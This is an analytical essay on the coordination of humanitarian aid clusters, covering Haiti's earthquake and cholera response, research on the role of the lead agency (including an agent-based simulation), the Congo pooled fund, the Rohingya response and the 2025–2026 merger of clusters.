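DARA's *Crisis report* also concluded that the sheer number of organizations and the failure to involve the Haitian state and civil society enough had weakened the clusters. It was unusually difficult to count the organizations or keep an accurate record of who was doing what and where. Some clusters coped by forming small advisory and technical groups, nicknamed "baby clusters", which the evaluators recommended for future disasters.

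Good leadership still seems to have made a difference. Grünewald and Binder singled out as successes the health and food clusters, under UN leadership, and the water cluster, under Haitian leadership. All three faced the same destruction and influx of NGOs as the other clusters. But they may also have had more capacity to begin with, so their success doesn't prove that leadership was the cause.

Haiti's shelter cluster changed leads in 2010 without anyone being dismissed. *A Review of the IFRC-led Shelter Cluster Haiti 2010* (Davidson, 2011) recounts that IOM was originally to lead both shelter and camp management, but the disaster called for more capacity than it had, and the Red Cross federation quickly stepped in. The federation handed the role to the UN's housing agency in November 2010. It had never accepted the last-resort duty, so for most of the year the cluster had a lead with more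 capacity than IOM but no provider of last resort.

### Cholera

In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti for the first time in a century. The disease kills by dehydration but is easy to treat with fluids, and clean water and sanitation can stop it from spreading. Policy Options reported in 2012 that the epidemic had caused 524,000 cases and 7,000 deaths, a death rate of about 1.3 per cent. At the height of the epidemic, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had some 4,000 staff in more than 75 treatment facilities and treated nearly a third of all patients.

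Unni Krishnan Karunakara, then MSF's international president, visited Port-au-Prince that winter. In December, after cholera had killed at least 2,500 people, he wrote in MSF's *Where aid failed* that MSF and a brigade of Cuban doctors were treating hundreds of patients a day, but few other agencies seemed to be taking critical measures against the disease. He asked how this could happen in a small, accessible country with one of the world's largest and best-funded aid operations. He put the number of NGOs at 12,000, far above the evaluators' figure, which covered only international organizations that had provided aid.

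Karunakara's *Inadequate cholera response in Haiti largely because of failed aid structure*, a newspaper version of the article, blames the coordination system more directly, saying it gave legitimacy to NGOs that claimed responsibility for health or sanitation in an area but lacked the staff or know-how to do the work. This can be worse than having no assignment, because a claimed area looks covered on a 3W map and a more capable organization may go elsewhere. Groupe URD's *Haiti the limits of the aid system* (2012) summarizes a 2012 MSF article that went further, arguing that the aid system itself created "roadblocks" to an effective response.

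MSF saw the epidemic firsthand, but it was also judging its peers and had chosen to stay outside the cluster approach. Grünewald and Binder had finished their fieldwork before the outbreak. The IASC had planned a second phase of their evaluation for October but postponed it, partly because of the cholera, according to *Inter-agency real-time evaluation of the humanitarian response to the earthquake in Haiti*. Binder noted in *Is the Humanitarian Failure in Haiti a System Failure?* (2013) that it had become common among aid workers to call the responses to the earthquake and the epidemic a failure.

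It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to the clusters. MSF (2011), in an evaluation of its own work, described extremely difficult circumstances, including cholera spreading rapidly in a country already in crisis. Other organizations must have treated many of the patients MSF did not, because severe cholera often kills people who get no care and the overall death rate was low. Still, MSF did a large share of the work without an assigned duty, because it had trained people and was willing to send them.

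### Heath's case against command

J. Benton Heath, a lawyer, argues that top-down control of clusters can't work, even with better officials. He leaves open whether clusters improve coordination and asks who controls the power they create. Naming an organization as lead gives its habits and principles more influence over a response, as happened with IOM in Haiti's camps. If nobody supervises the lead, this influence goes unchecked.

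Heath accepts that Humanitarian Coordinators are overstretched and that OCHA can't closely manage so many. But he thinks the deeper problem is the organizations' autonomy. NGOs have no legal obligation to work with the UN, so a cluster needs their consent. Donors also like to have several organizations to choose from. Many NGOs guard their independence because they want to stay neutral in a war, while the UN may be keeping the peace or supporting the government. The same UN official may be responsible for both aid and politics. These aims mix more at higher levels of decision-making, which gives NGOs more reason to keep their distance. A chain of command strong enough to control them could therefore drive them away.

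He proposes instead that cluster members monitor each other. Each local cluster would write precise but provisional rules, such as how much water to supply per person. A member could depart from a rule if it explained why and reported what happened. The members would review the results together and revise the rule. OCHA would pass on what they learned, so that a cluster in Haiti could use a solution from Pakistan. UN officials would keep some authority, including the power to impose sanctions, but only to make sure members disclosed their results and let the right people take part.

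In Chad, for example, the water cluster used international standards for the amount of water each person should get. Some NGOs wanted to change the standards because meeting them strained natural resources and worsened local conflicts, but the lead resisted. Under Heath's scheme, the NGOs could have tried a different amount and reported the results. Clusters in the Kivu provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo already did something similar by sending each other recommendations and following them up at joint meetings. Although these clusters had relatively good funding and a strong OCHA office nearby, the rest of the country learned little from them.

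Heath calls his proposal a high-risk strategy. He thinks most of what evaluators call peer review is little more than peer pressure. An agency that criticizes another can expect criticism in return, and donors may then give less to everyone, so agencies have reason to protect each other. A group of large NGOs had tried a more formal method, in which two agencies reviewed a third, with an outside consultant to prevent collusion. The individual reports stayed private, and the group had begun only three reviews since 2002. Heath's proposal also depends on giving aid recipients a real say, which clusters had rarely done.

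### Would stronger authority work better?

Heath's argument is convincing for NGOs, which can leave a cluster if they dislike its orders, but weaker for the UN agencies that lead most clusters. These agencies accepted the role and can't object to the Humanitarian Coordinator being a UN official, although each has its own budget and mandate. A Coordinator could have more power over the lead agencies without having any over the other members.

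The Democratic Republic of Congo gives some support to this middle course. Its Humanitarian Coordinator pressed the leads harder than the Coordinators in the other five countries did, but this doesn't seem to have driven other organizations away. Steets and colleagues list ten organizations that shared the leadership or running of clusters there with UN agencies. This is only one case, and the Coordinator made requests rather than giving orders.

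Peer review can expose a badly designed project or a lead that neglects its members, but it is less useful when every member has the same reason to stay away, and better procedures wouldn't change that. If five NGOs have all declined to send trucks to a remote district, none is well placed to shame the others. Reviewing also takes time, and each member may prefer to leave it to somebody else.

Orders and threats have limits too, because they can't give an agency the trucks to deliver water or an NGO the knowledge to treat cholera. In Haiti, authority would have been most useful for turning down organizations that claimed work they couldn't do. Stronger authority and peer review could work together here. Other members are probably the best judges of competence, but they may hesitate to turn away a rival, so a Humanitarian Coordinator is better placed to act on their judgment.

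### What an assignment is worth on its own

The value of a lead that has no reserve money and no power to punish depends on why the gaps exist. Suppose a cluster has 100 gaps, in these invented proportions:

| Why the gap is open | Gaps | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A willing organization has money and staff but doesn't know where to go | 40 | A lead that directs it |
| Nobody has the money | 30 | A last-resort fund or more donations |
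| Fighting or a closed road blocks access | 20 | Negotiation |
| Organizations could go but prefer other work | 10 | Pressure, sanctions or a lead that goes itself |

A lead agency with only its title could fill the first 40 gaps. It could also appeal for money and access, and would sometimes get them. A fund would help with some of the next 30, while sanctions would mainly affect the last 10. The real proportions are unknown and surely vary between crises. But leads filled gaps themselves mainly when they had money, so a fund would probably achieve more than sanctions in most places. If organizations wanted only to help, few of the last 10 gaps would remain, but the other 90 would be just as hard to fill.

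The lead deserves credit for only some of the first 40 gaps. If organizations would have found 25 of them on their own, the lead adds only 15. If organizations also leave 5 other gaps unfilled because they assume the lead will deal with them, the net gain falls to 10. A lead can avoid much of this loss by announcing early which gaps it can't fill, and the only drawback is some embarrassment.

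## Should a lead agency also run its own programmes?

A lead agency should probably run its own programmes, but the person who coordinates the cluster should have no part in managing them. Stoddard and colleagues (2007) found that agencies without field operations made poor leads. Ruesch, Tarakci and colleagues (2022), in *Orchestrating coordination among humanitarian organizations*, found that a lead with its own operations weakens trust among the members, who then coordinate less well. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the ideal lead in the 2022 study still holds most of the resources.

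### Why field presence helps

Stoddard and colleagues called it a "persistent fallacy" that an agency can coordinate well where it has only a minimal presence. Such agencies lacked credibility with the organizations doing the work and didn't know the area well enough to settle disagreements among them. Members were more likely to think a cluster had added value where the lead had brought in more capacity, as in health and water in Chad and protection in Uganda and Somalia. Steets and colleagues later found clusters that often served to collect information for lead agencies whose own staff couldn't reach the field for security reasons, and members saw little point in those meetings.

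It makes sense for a lead agency to run its own programmes. An agency that runs water programmes knows what a truck costs and which roads flood, so it can judge whether a cluster member has a good reason for staying away. It can also step in itself, as IOM did in Haiti's camps.

However, some of the praise for well-resourced leads may come from organizations that depend on them for money. Steets and colleagues found that several clusters, especially under the World Food Programme and UNHCR, consisted mainly of the lead's own contractors. Such organizations have reason to welcome a well-funded lead regardless of how well it coordinates.

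The criteria for choosing leads also favour agencies with large operations, since those the Logistics Cluster lists include presence and capacity.

### What members of the logistics cluster said

Ruesch and colleagues studied the logistics cluster, which the World Food Programme usually leads. Over seven months, they interviewed 21 people for about an hour each. Sixteen worked for member organizations, only one of them local, and five worked for the cluster. The researchers grouped the answers into themes and compared these with a recording of one meeting and the minutes of 163 others. They also counted attendance in 900 sets of minutes from 45 countries. On average, ten people attended a meeting, fewer than two of them from local organizations.

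The explanation centres on "swift trust". People who have just met in an emergency don't have time to get to know each other, so they start by assuming that the others are or aren't trustworthy and adjust as they go. Cluster members wanted help with transport and storage from the lead, the World Food Programme. But it was also moving its own food, and members suspected it of putting its own cargo first. One former coordinator said that it did, and that it also used the cluster to influence the strategy of the whole operation. A supply chain director said that NGOs had set up a separate group in which everyone had the same power.

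Other interviewees described coordinators who avoided this suspicion. One said that members greatly respected a coordinator who behaved as if completely independent of the World Food Programme. The former coordinator recalled that questions about hidden agendas largely went away during a time when there were no operations to look after. So the coordinators described in the interviews differed mostly in whether they acted for the members or for their employer, and they usually had the same employer.

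None of this shows how often the lead favoured itself, and Ruesch and colleagues acknowledge that members who wanted the lead's resources may have exaggerated the harm. Still, the suspicion is understandable. Stoddard and colleagues reported that in the second global appeal for clusters, the World Food Programme received 117 per cent of what it had requested as logistics lead, while only one of the other eight agencies in the logistics appeal received anything. Donors made that choice, but an agency that got nothing might well have wondered how hard the lead had argued on its behalf.

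### A simulated disaster

The interviews covered no cluster without a lead, so Ruesch and colleagues made the comparison with an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which each organization follows simple rules and their interactions produce the result. Ten organizations, including the lead, serve 30 regions. Each region needs random amounts of five resources, which could be trucks, staff or warehouse space. In the main version, the organizations together have exactly enough to meet every need.

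Local organizations make up 15 per cent of the group, and each works in a tenth of the 30 regions. International organizations work in half of the regions, and the lead monitors all of them. The more regions an organization covers, the less accurate its estimates of need. At the start, every organization trusts the lead, and about half of the possible ties between organizations exist.

Each round represents a meeting. The lead first compares estimates with the members. If it thinks a region needs five trucks and a member thinks one, both change their estimate to three. Then each organization, in random order, picks the region it believes is worst off. If it has enough resources, it covers the need itself. If not, it asks an organization it trusts, which helps only if it has picked the same region. An organization that is refused help stops trusting the one that refused and doesn't ask it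 again. The researchers ran the 20-round model 1,000 times to reduce the effect of chance.

They compared three roles for the lead:

| Role | Picks a region of its own? | What happens when a member asks it for resources |
|---|---|---|
| Pure facilitator | No | It gives what it has, whichever region the member has picked |
| Dual role | Yes | It helps only if the member has picked the same region |
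| No involvement | No | Members can't ask, and the lead's resources stay out of the response |

The group met the most need with a pure facilitator, less with a dual-role lead and least with no lead. The dual-role lead also left more resources unused and more ties broken. Ruesch and colleagues show the differences as curves and give no percentages in the text.

The size of the facilitator's advantage over the dual role depended on the setting. The researchers varied the share of possible ties of trust in place at the start from 10 to 90 per cent. With few ties, organizations barely exchanged resources, and the facilitator's advantage grew as ties increased. Beyond a certain point, more trust stopped helping, because well-connected organizations with wrong information quickly used up the group's resources. A facilitator also did better the more of all resources it held, across shares from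 10 to 90 per cent. Results improved with more local organizations and worsened with more regions. The facilitator stayed ahead whether the group had 50 or 150 per cent of the resources it needed. Ruesch and colleagues still allow for a dual role when the few organizations at a meeting together cover too little of the disaster area.

### What the simulation can't settle

The simulated facilitator differs from a dual-role lead in two ways: it has no priorities of its own, and it grants every request it can. Suppose a member needs four trucks for a region, has one and asks the lead for three. A facilitator hands them over. A dual-role lead that has picked another region refuses and loses the member's trust. The refusal itself may do little harm, since the three trucks can go to the other region. In the model, the damage comes partly from the lead acting on its own poor estimates and partly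 from its growing isolation, which leaves it with poor information and resources that nobody requests.

Ruesch and colleagues also ran a version in which members could return to the lead after a refusal, and got similar results. This suggests that the facilitator's generosity matters at least as much as the trust it keeps.

The comparison with no lead is even less informative. If the lead holds 80 per cent of the resources and stays away, the others can meet only about 20 per cent of the need, however well they coordinate. That shortfall comes from losing the lead's resources, so it is weak evidence of how much its leadership helps.

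Most importantly, both kinds of lead start with the same knowledge and trust in the model. Stoddard and colleagues objected in the 2007 evaluation that an agency without field operations has less of both, so the simulation isn't evidence against their objection. One of Ruesch and colleagues' own interviewees described such a disadvantage in Yemen, where the World Food Programme had nobody on the ground and depended on another organization for much of its information. A useful further test would start the facilitator with worse estimates and fewer ties, and measure how large these handicaps must be before the dual-role lead does better.

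The simulation also doesn't independently confirm the interviews, because its rules came largely from them and logistics cluster staff checked the design. It shows that the interviewees' account is coherent and that the same ranking holds across many settings, but it can't show how often real leads refuse requests or how many members give up on those leads afterwards.

The simulated organizations have no budgets or reputations to protect. They refuse each other because they disagree about which region is worst off, so a dual role can cause trouble even among organizations that only want to help. But the rule about cutting ties is harsh for such a group, because a well-meaning organization that knew why the lead had refused would have little reason to stop trusting it.

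### Passing on good information

An earlier simulation, by Altay and Pal in 2014, compared leads that passed on all the information they received, leads that passed on only what was relevant to each member, and leads that also filtered for quality. Ruesch and colleagues cite it as evidence that having a lead improves the spread of information and the response.

Quality matters because, in their own model, a lead can spread information faster and still leave the best-informed member worse off. A local organization's typical error is a tenth of the lead's, because it watches 3 regions and the lead watches 30. If their errors are independent and both adopt the average of their estimates, the lead's error falls by half, but the local organization's grows about fivefold. A lead that weighted the two estimates by accuracy would give the local one 100 times the weight of its own. This is a reason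 to find out who knows a district best before circulating a single figure for everyone to use.

### When the cluster hands out money

Many leads also pay their members, and an NGO waiting for a payment is in a poor position to criticize the agency that owes it. As aid to the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda grew between 2004 and 2006, the share going directly to NGOs fell by 37 per cent in Congo and 26 per cent in Uganda, according to Stoddard and colleagues. They attributed this to a new multi-donor fund in Congo, which went mostly to UN agencies, and to lead agencies using extra money to meet their cluster commitments. More of the NGOs' money therefore came through UN agencies, and it sometimes took six months or more to reach the NGOs.

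The Congolese fund was open to national and international NGOs as well as the UN, and at first the clusters helped decide which projects it paid for. In 2007 this seemed to be working. Stoddard and colleagues found that cluster members set priorities best when they had a compelling reason to, such as dividing up the fund, although some people worried that the clusters would lose cohesion without the money.

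By 2009 the drawbacks were clearer. Steets and colleagues found that the arrangement had given clusters the means to carry out their joint strategies, but had also damaged relations among members. Members bargained over which projects to support, which sometimes lowered the quality of those that won funding. Suppose ten members each propose a project and the fund can pay for six. Any six members who agree to back one another can take all the money, even if the other four have better projects.

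Under a new system, the clusters only set priorities and criteria. *Pour un processus de sélection des projets du Pooled Fund clarifié* (Projet ONG et réforme humanitaire, 2010), written by a group of NGOs, describes the rules for 2010. Committees of aid agencies in each province defined a strategy, and the Humanitarian Coordinator set an amount for each cluster and province. Members can't trade favours over a rule, such as serving the districts with the least water first, as easily as over a grant. The conflict of interest remains, since a member that works only in the north can still argue that the north should come first.

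Even after the change, Binder, de Geoffroy and Sokpoh (2010), in *Democratic Republic of Congo*, found that fund business took up a lot of meeting time and could undo gains in quality and partnership. They wanted the fund's board to explain its decisions. Projects that spanned several sectors also remained hard to fund.

Congo's water cluster, led by UNICEF, shared resources without dividing up grants. It had arranged for five regional depots of supplies that any agency in the sector could use. This is close to what the simulated facilitator does, and it works for goods that one organization can easily hand to another. It would be harder for a protection cluster, because much of what its lead can offer is trained staff.

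### NGO co-leads

One remedy is to share leadership with an NGO. In some clusters the NGO is a full co-lead, and in others it only helps run the meetings, usually as a "co-facilitator". Steets and colleagues found that both arrangements generally made clusters more credible to other NGOs. The arrangements also kept clusters working in places UN staff couldn't enter for security reasons.

NGOs sometimes turned the role down. Some couldn't afford to pay a coordinator, some feared that the UN agency would dominate them, and some wanted to stay free to criticize it. Most were also unwilling or unable to accept the duty of provider of last resort at national level, as Stoddard and colleagues had found earlier. In Congo, Binder and colleagues reported that other organizations often pushed NGOs that lacked the capacity into co-facilitating, and that nobody was sure what the job involved, even though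 it had written terms of reference. Some lead agencies also resisted sharing the role. In 2007, people most often mentioned the World Health Organization in Congo as an example.

UN agencies have been slow to share cluster leadership with NGOs. The UN's share of national leadership roles fell from 57 per cent in 2021 to 54 per cent in 2023, while the NGO share rose, according to Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at national level*. The longest-standing shared arrangement is in education, where UNICEF and Save the Children both recruit coordinators. By 2024 it covered 26 national clusters with more than 850 partner organizations, 60 per cent of them local, according to *Responsibilities Successes and Struggles of Education Clusters* (2026).

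An NGO co-lead doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because most NGOs able to take the job also run programmes. The cluster then has two leads with interests of their own. This may still help, because neither can easily favour itself without the other noticing. But it will help much less if the NGO depends on the UN agency for funding.

### Separating the coordinator from the programme

The other remedy is to appoint a coordinator who manages no programme. The cluster can still draw on the agency's knowledge, stocks and field staff, but the coordinator no longer has the most direct reason to favour the agency. Stoddard and colleagues' evidence fits this arrangement better than their remarks about field presence might suggest. The best coordinators they heard about helped members reach decisions rather than directing them, but were senior enough in their own agencies to get things done.

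The case for paying someone to coordinate full time is weaker in a long crisis. Binder and colleagues found that people in Congo disagreed about the value of dedicated coordinators and worried about bureaucracy. They recommended full-time coordinators for sudden crises, such as a volcanic eruption or a massive outbreak of violence, and part-time ones otherwise, with most of the resources going to the provinces. Steets and colleagues had a similar concern about countries that had full-time coordinators in the capital but not in the provinces, where most coordination is needed. Even so, 77 per cent of Congo's clusters still had dedicated coordinators in 2024, according to Humanitarian Action.

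A part-time coordinator could spend the rest of her time coordinating a second cluster or training local organizations, instead of managing a programme. That would address much of Binder and colleagues' objection about cost without bringing back the conflict of interest.

Even a full-time coordinator works for the lead agency, which decides her next job. In 2007, some non-UN participants pointed out to Stoddard and colleagues that agencies hadn't changed their performance appraisals to reflect coordinators' duties to other organizations. Two years later, Steets and colleagues found that managers often resented the time their staff spent on coordination. An appraisal that included cluster members' views would give coordinators a reason to take the members' side.

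Ruesch and colleagues would go further and, wherever possible, choose leads that run no programmes of their own. That seems a mistake in most sectors, since such an agency would often lack the field knowledge that members expect and would find it hard to act as provider of last resort. Their second-best proposal is more practical. The lead should state openly how much of its budget it is offering to the cluster and how much it needs for its own work. Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where Tarakci worked, adds that the lead's staff should record how they allocate resources and why.

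Such records would also provide better evidence than interviews or simulations. Suppose a logistics lead published every request for space on its planes, and the list showed it had accepted 90 per cent of its own urgent medical cargo but only 60 per cent of other organizations'. The lead would need to explain the difference. If the rates were about equal, members would have less reason to suspect it of favouring its own cargo, and it could go on running its own programmes.

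## Which needs fall between clusters, and does merging them help?

When aid is divided by sector, some needs fall between sectors. Toilets in schools concern several clusters, and land disputes have often had no cluster working on them. Merging clusters can help with a need that falls between them, because one lead is then responsible for all of it. But the mergers of 2025 and 2026 left several troublesome boundaries in place and turned others into divisions within a cluster.

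### Toilets, land and classrooms

In 2010 Steets and colleagues found that the water and sanitation, education and health clusters overlapped on schools without toilets. This overlap can waste effort if each cluster sends a team to the same school, or leave the school without help if each expects another to go. The cluster leads are then in the same position as the two agencies in the team-sending example, even though each lead has a clear assignment.

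In Myanmar and Uganda, the clusters did not deal properly with land. A family may come home to find someone else farming its field. The food cluster can deliver seed and the shelter cluster can deliver roofing, and both can report success, but the family has nowhere to plant or build until somebody settles the claim.

In Haiti, displaced families were using schools as shelters, which kept children out of the classrooms. Somebody had to decide how long the families could stay and where they would go next. The shelter and education clusters each had a lead, but neither could settle this alone because no lead has authority over another.

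### Why clusters coordinated poorly with one another

Eleven clusters make 55 possible pairs. Many pairs have little to discuss, but someone has to notice which ones need to talk. By custom this job fell to OCHA and the Humanitarian Coordinator, though Steets and colleagues found OCHA's role in it poorly defined. Clusters met with each other in most countries, but participants mainly exchanged information. They did not systematically look for shared problems or follow up on those they found.

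The Humanitarian Country Team had the seniority to settle disputes between clusters. But its members attended as heads of their agencies, and they often couldn't speak for the clusters those agencies led because they knew too little about them. *Inclusive Coordination* (Konyndyk, Saez and Worden, 2020), a Center for Global Development paper, adds that each cluster has a large agency behind it, but no agency has a similar stake in the group that connects the clusters.

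Three clusters had subjects so broad that they might have helped connect the others. Camp coordination covers every service in a camp, but the cluster lacked the capacity to organize them all. Protection can extend to almost any kind of aid if people have a right to it, and the cluster sometimes duplicated OCHA's information collection. The early recovery cluster came closest to connecting the others. It set up a popular task force on street cleaning in Haiti and a workshop for all the clusters in the Palestinian territory, but in most cases it had neither the staff nor the mandate to follow up.

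The Democratic Republic of Congo did better, partly because its clusters used joint meetings to follow up on their recommendations to one another. They also used these meetings to set up temporary groups for problems that needed several clusters. In North Kivu, each forum had written terms of reference covering its purpose, members, schedule and sometimes its agenda, so people knew where to take a problem.

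OCHA's office there was strong, and Steets and colleagues also found that, across countries and provinces, clusters worked better where OCHA worked better. OCHA may have had its best offices in places that were easier to coordinate for other reasons, so the correlation alone doesn't prove much. Still, a well-staffed office could plausibly help with work that no cluster regards as its own.

Other countries tried narrower remedies. Myanmar had a working group on water scarcity, and the Palestinian territory had groups on drought. Chad merged clusters that were likely to overlap, 15 years before the global system did.

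### Refugees and everyone else

Another boundary depends on people's legal status. UNHCR coordinates aid to refugees under its own Refugee Coordination Model rather than through clusters. This division is simple in a country where everyone in need is a refugee, but refugees often live in the same town as internally displaced people and residents who are just as poor.

For these places, UNHCR and OCHA wrote the *Joint UNHCR-OCHA Note on Mixed Situations Coordination in Practice* (2014). It applies when a country has both a Humanitarian Coordinator and a refugee operation led by UNHCR, and it lists the duties of each side. According to SSWM, an online reference on water and sanitation, it transfers no responsibility from one side to the other, so the boundary between them is clearer but still exists.

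Konyndyk and colleagues think the note has reduced friction somewhat, but they object that equal treatment of refugees and their neighbours is not among its aims. In 2020, the refugee appeals were for $798 per person, while the appeals mostly for other people were for $201. These figures are amounts requested, not received, and refugees may have fewer other sources of help. But a gap that wide needs an explanation, and neither system is responsible for comparing the two groups' needs.

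Agencies have also duplicated coordination. UNHCR sets up its own working groups for each sector, and other agencies have often set up clusters alongside them, according to *Lessons from Refugee Response Coordination*. An NGO that supplies water to both groups of people might then have to attend two water meetings.

### The Rohingya response

The system's rules left little doubt that UNHCR should lead the response to the Rohingya crisis. The Rohingya are a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar. When the army attacked them in August 2017, nearly three-quarters of a million fled to Bangladesh within three months, joining others who had fled earlier. UNHCR normally leads the response when people are refugees, and IOM's own emergency manual describes IOM as a partner in such cases.

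But Bangladesh had not wanted to call most of the Rohingya "refugees." It had limited UNHCR to two registered camps, which held about 34,000 people, and in 2013 asked IOM to coordinate aid to the rest. After other agencies criticized IOM's coordination, IOM designed a new structure in 2016 that looked much like the clusters. The government kept IOM as the lead after the 2017 exodus, which Humanitarian Practice Network's *When the rubber hits the road* describes as at odds with UNHCR's usual role.

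*Independent evaluation of UNHCR’s emergency response to the Rohingya refugees influx* (Sida, Jahan and colleagues, 2018) drew on more than 120 interviews with people involved in the response and on discussions with refugees. The evaluation found that UNHCR spent the first two weeks unsure whether it could work outside the registered camps. UNHCR flew in emergency staff anyway, and in mid-September a directive from the prime minister allowed it to work throughout the region.

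By January 2018, IOM, UNHCR and the UN Resident Coordinator (the UN's most senior official in the country) shared the leadership in the capital. The person coordinating the sectors near the camps answered to all three, and difficult decisions were delayed when they disagreed. IOM and UNHCR also divided the camps, each taking about half the refugees. They used different standards and data collection systems, so the quality of services depended partly on which camp a family was in. Sida and colleagues concluded that no single entity was in charge.

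The response still saved many lives. Death rates stayed below emergency thresholds for most of the first year, whereas 10,000 Rohingya had died in the camps in 1978. By the time of the evaluation, floods and landslides had directly killed only one person, even though the refugees were living on crowded, unstable hillsides. Experienced agencies with money evidently did a great deal of good despite the contested leadership.

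The damage was clearer in protection, which needed common standards across all the camps but did not become central to the joint plan until March 2018. Many latrines had no locks, lights or separate facilities for women until well into that year, and UNHCR did not receive a delivery of 80,000 locks until August. It's hard to blame the leadership structure for all of this, since any large agency could have bought locks. But a need can also go unmet because many agencies could meet it and none is required to.

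Sida and Schenkenberg (2019), in *Synthesis of Rohingya Response Evaluations of IOM, UNICEF and UNHCR*, call mixing the cluster approach with the refugee model a poor decision. They see considerable virtue in using either standard arrangement, because people know in advance what to expect. This matches the case of ten agencies and ten districts, where many plans would work, but only if everyone follows the same one.

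Sida led the first evaluation and co-wrote the second, so the two are not fully independent. UNHCR also commissioned the first, which recommended that UNHCR become the sole lead. However, UNICEF's separate evaluation too described the months spent designing a new structure as wasted. IOM's evaluation stressed that the government had asked IOM to take the role. That is a serious defence, because an international agreement on who leads has little effect if the host government has chosen another agency. This government had confined UNHCR to two camps and might not have accepted it as lead, whatever the other agencies said.

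### Dividing the work by area

Konyndyk and colleagues propose organizing aid mainly by place. Regional hubs would assess needs, plan the response, prepare funding appeals and coordinate delivery across every sector in their area. The clusters would still provide technical advice and standards. They would also keep some capacity to act as a last resort, run common services such as logistics, and look for gaps and duplication within their own sectors.

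Aid agencies tried something similar during the battle for Mosul, Iraq, in 2016 and 2017. The shelter cluster and its partners divided the outskirts of the city into five wedges along the river and the main roads. Each wedge had an organization that coordinated all kinds of aid, which made it easier to adapt as the front line moved. Some agencies had trouble fitting projects they had already planned into the wedges, and others didn't want to coordinate because they lacked the staff or expertise.

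In Mogadishu, the shelter, water and health clusters adopted a joint strategy for a large informal settlement called Zona K. It covered 16 projects by 14 organizations and had its own coordinator. Services fitted together better, but coordination reportedly worsened after the coordinator left. Organizations also returned to focusing on their own projects once they had secured funding.

In Afghanistan, the Norwegian Refugee Council opened community centres in eight districts, where returning refugees, displaced people and long-standing residents could all get information about services. The centres directly addressed the separation between aid for refugees and aid for everyone else. But the Council had no formal mandate to coordinate, so other agencies did not always respond when it pointed out a gap.

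These cases suggest that area-based coordination can work, but they don't show that it works better than clusters. Konyndyk and colleagues drew them mostly from a collection of case studies, other publications and interviews, without comparing them to similar places where agencies had kept the usual system. Agencies may also be more likely to write up experiments that went reasonably well.

Area boundaries also cause problems, as the divided Rohingya camps showed. In the invented example of the district short of water, the cluster coordinator could see six organizations drilling wells in the next district. Someone responsible only for the dry district might not know about them, and someone responsible only for the next district would have little reason to send them away. Cholera can also spread between areas, and displaced people can leave the area whose plan includes them.

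Under the hybrid scheme, the water cluster would still watch for such imbalances. Every water project would involve both a hub and a cluster, and the two could disagree. The paper gives operational decisions to the hubs and lets the clusters challenge their priorities, but it acknowledges that each country would need to spell out the division of authority. Agency heads in the capital have resisted giving up authority. In Nigeria, they agreed to move decisions to a hub in the north-east only after a visiting group of emergency directors criticized the response.

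### The 2025 merger proposal

In March 2025, amid deep funding cuts, the Emergency Relief Coordinator launched a broad reform of the aid system called the Humanitarian Reset. That June, Ted Chaiban of UNICEF and Gabriella Waaijman of Save the Children, who chaired an IASC policy group, sent the heads of the IASC organizations a plan for the clusters. There were then eleven clusters, and the protection cluster had four sub-groups, known as areas of responsibility, for child protection, gender-based violence, mine action, and housing, land and property. *The humanitarian Reset* (Chaiban and Waaijman, 2025) proposed eight clusters and no sub-groups.

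| Cluster in the proposal | What it would combine |
|---|---|
| Land and shelter | Shelter; camp coordination and management; housing, land and property |
| Protection | Protection; child protection; gender-based violence; mine action |
| Services | Logistics; emergency telecommunications |
| Education, food security, health, nutrition, water and sanitation | Five separate clusters, as before |

Early recovery would stop being a cluster and become a link to longer-term development work. Humanitarian Coordinators and country teams would still decide which clusters their country needed and could merge more of them locally.

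Chaiban and Waaijman list eight criteria that made clusters better candidates for merging: similar partners, similar expertise, the same government ministry, the same means of delivery, the same people to serve, related objectives, shared funding sources, and a chance to save effort by combining. The plan includes no scores, so it's unclear how much each criterion counted.

Chaiban and Waaijman rejected two other mergers. They thought health and nutrition involved expertise and ministries that were too different, and that a merger could dilute each cluster's goals, although the two clusters share some partners and may deliver aid in the same ways. They kept shelter separate from water and sanitation because the lead agencies have different skills and many people who need clean water don't need a home.

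Both decisions seem reasonable, but most of the criteria measure how similar two clusters are, not how many needs fall between them. Logistics and telecommunications met the criteria easily because the World Food Programme already led both, and it could presumably have solved many problems between them without a merger. Education and water would score badly, even though school toilets fall between them.

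Chaiban and Waaijman warned that mergers could lose expertise, making responses costly and poor in quality. A global model might also be too rigid for some countries and leave people there unsure of their roles. They recommended keeping the essential specialists, passing on their knowledge and letting each country adapt the structure. They also wanted cluster coordinators to share an office and report partly to the Humanitarian Coordinator. This arrangement may do more for school toilets than any of the mergers, because it brings together the people who need to agree.

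### What has merged so far

The IASC then announced the reduction to eight clusters, according to the Global Nutrition Cluster. The largest change is in shelter. In November 2025 the merged cluster took the name Shelter, Land and Site Coordination, and its members learned that IOM and the Red Cross federation would lead it (Global Shelter Cluster, *Strategic Advisory Group Meeting Notes*, 2025). The two organizations announced on 19 February 2026 that they had taken over joint leadership, according to the federation (IFRC, 2026).

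UNHCR gave up its global role in the cluster but said it would keep the country clusters it leads. Those clusters therefore have a different lead from the two agencies that lead globally. The federation refused to be the provider of last resort when it first took on shelter, so it matters whether IOM now has that duty for the whole wider cluster.

The protection cluster and its three remaining sub-groups have worked as one global team since February 2026, and the IASC issued guidance on the merger in March. The Global Protection Cluster is helping country clusters carry out the merger. Logistics and emergency telecommunications have moved more slowly. Their coordinators held two workshops in December 2025 to plan a merger during 2026, according to the telecommunications cluster (ETC).

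Some countries had merged their clusters before the global clusters merged. Global Shelter Cluster's *SAG meeting* (2025), a set of slides from that August, lists six countries with a merged cluster of some kind, including Nigeria, Mali and Afghanistan. Of the 43 countries with an active group for shelter, camps or land, 17 had groups for all three subjects, 12 for two, and 14 for only one. Those 14 had nothing to merge, though the new cluster could still draw attention to the subjects that had no group.

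### Do wider clusters remove the boundaries?

The merger most clearly helps with land. A coordinator responsible for both shelter and land can't treat a family's disputed plot as another cluster's problem, and donors and the Humanitarian Coordinator know whom to ask about it. Land was previously handled by a group within the protection cluster, but that group was active in only 19 countries.

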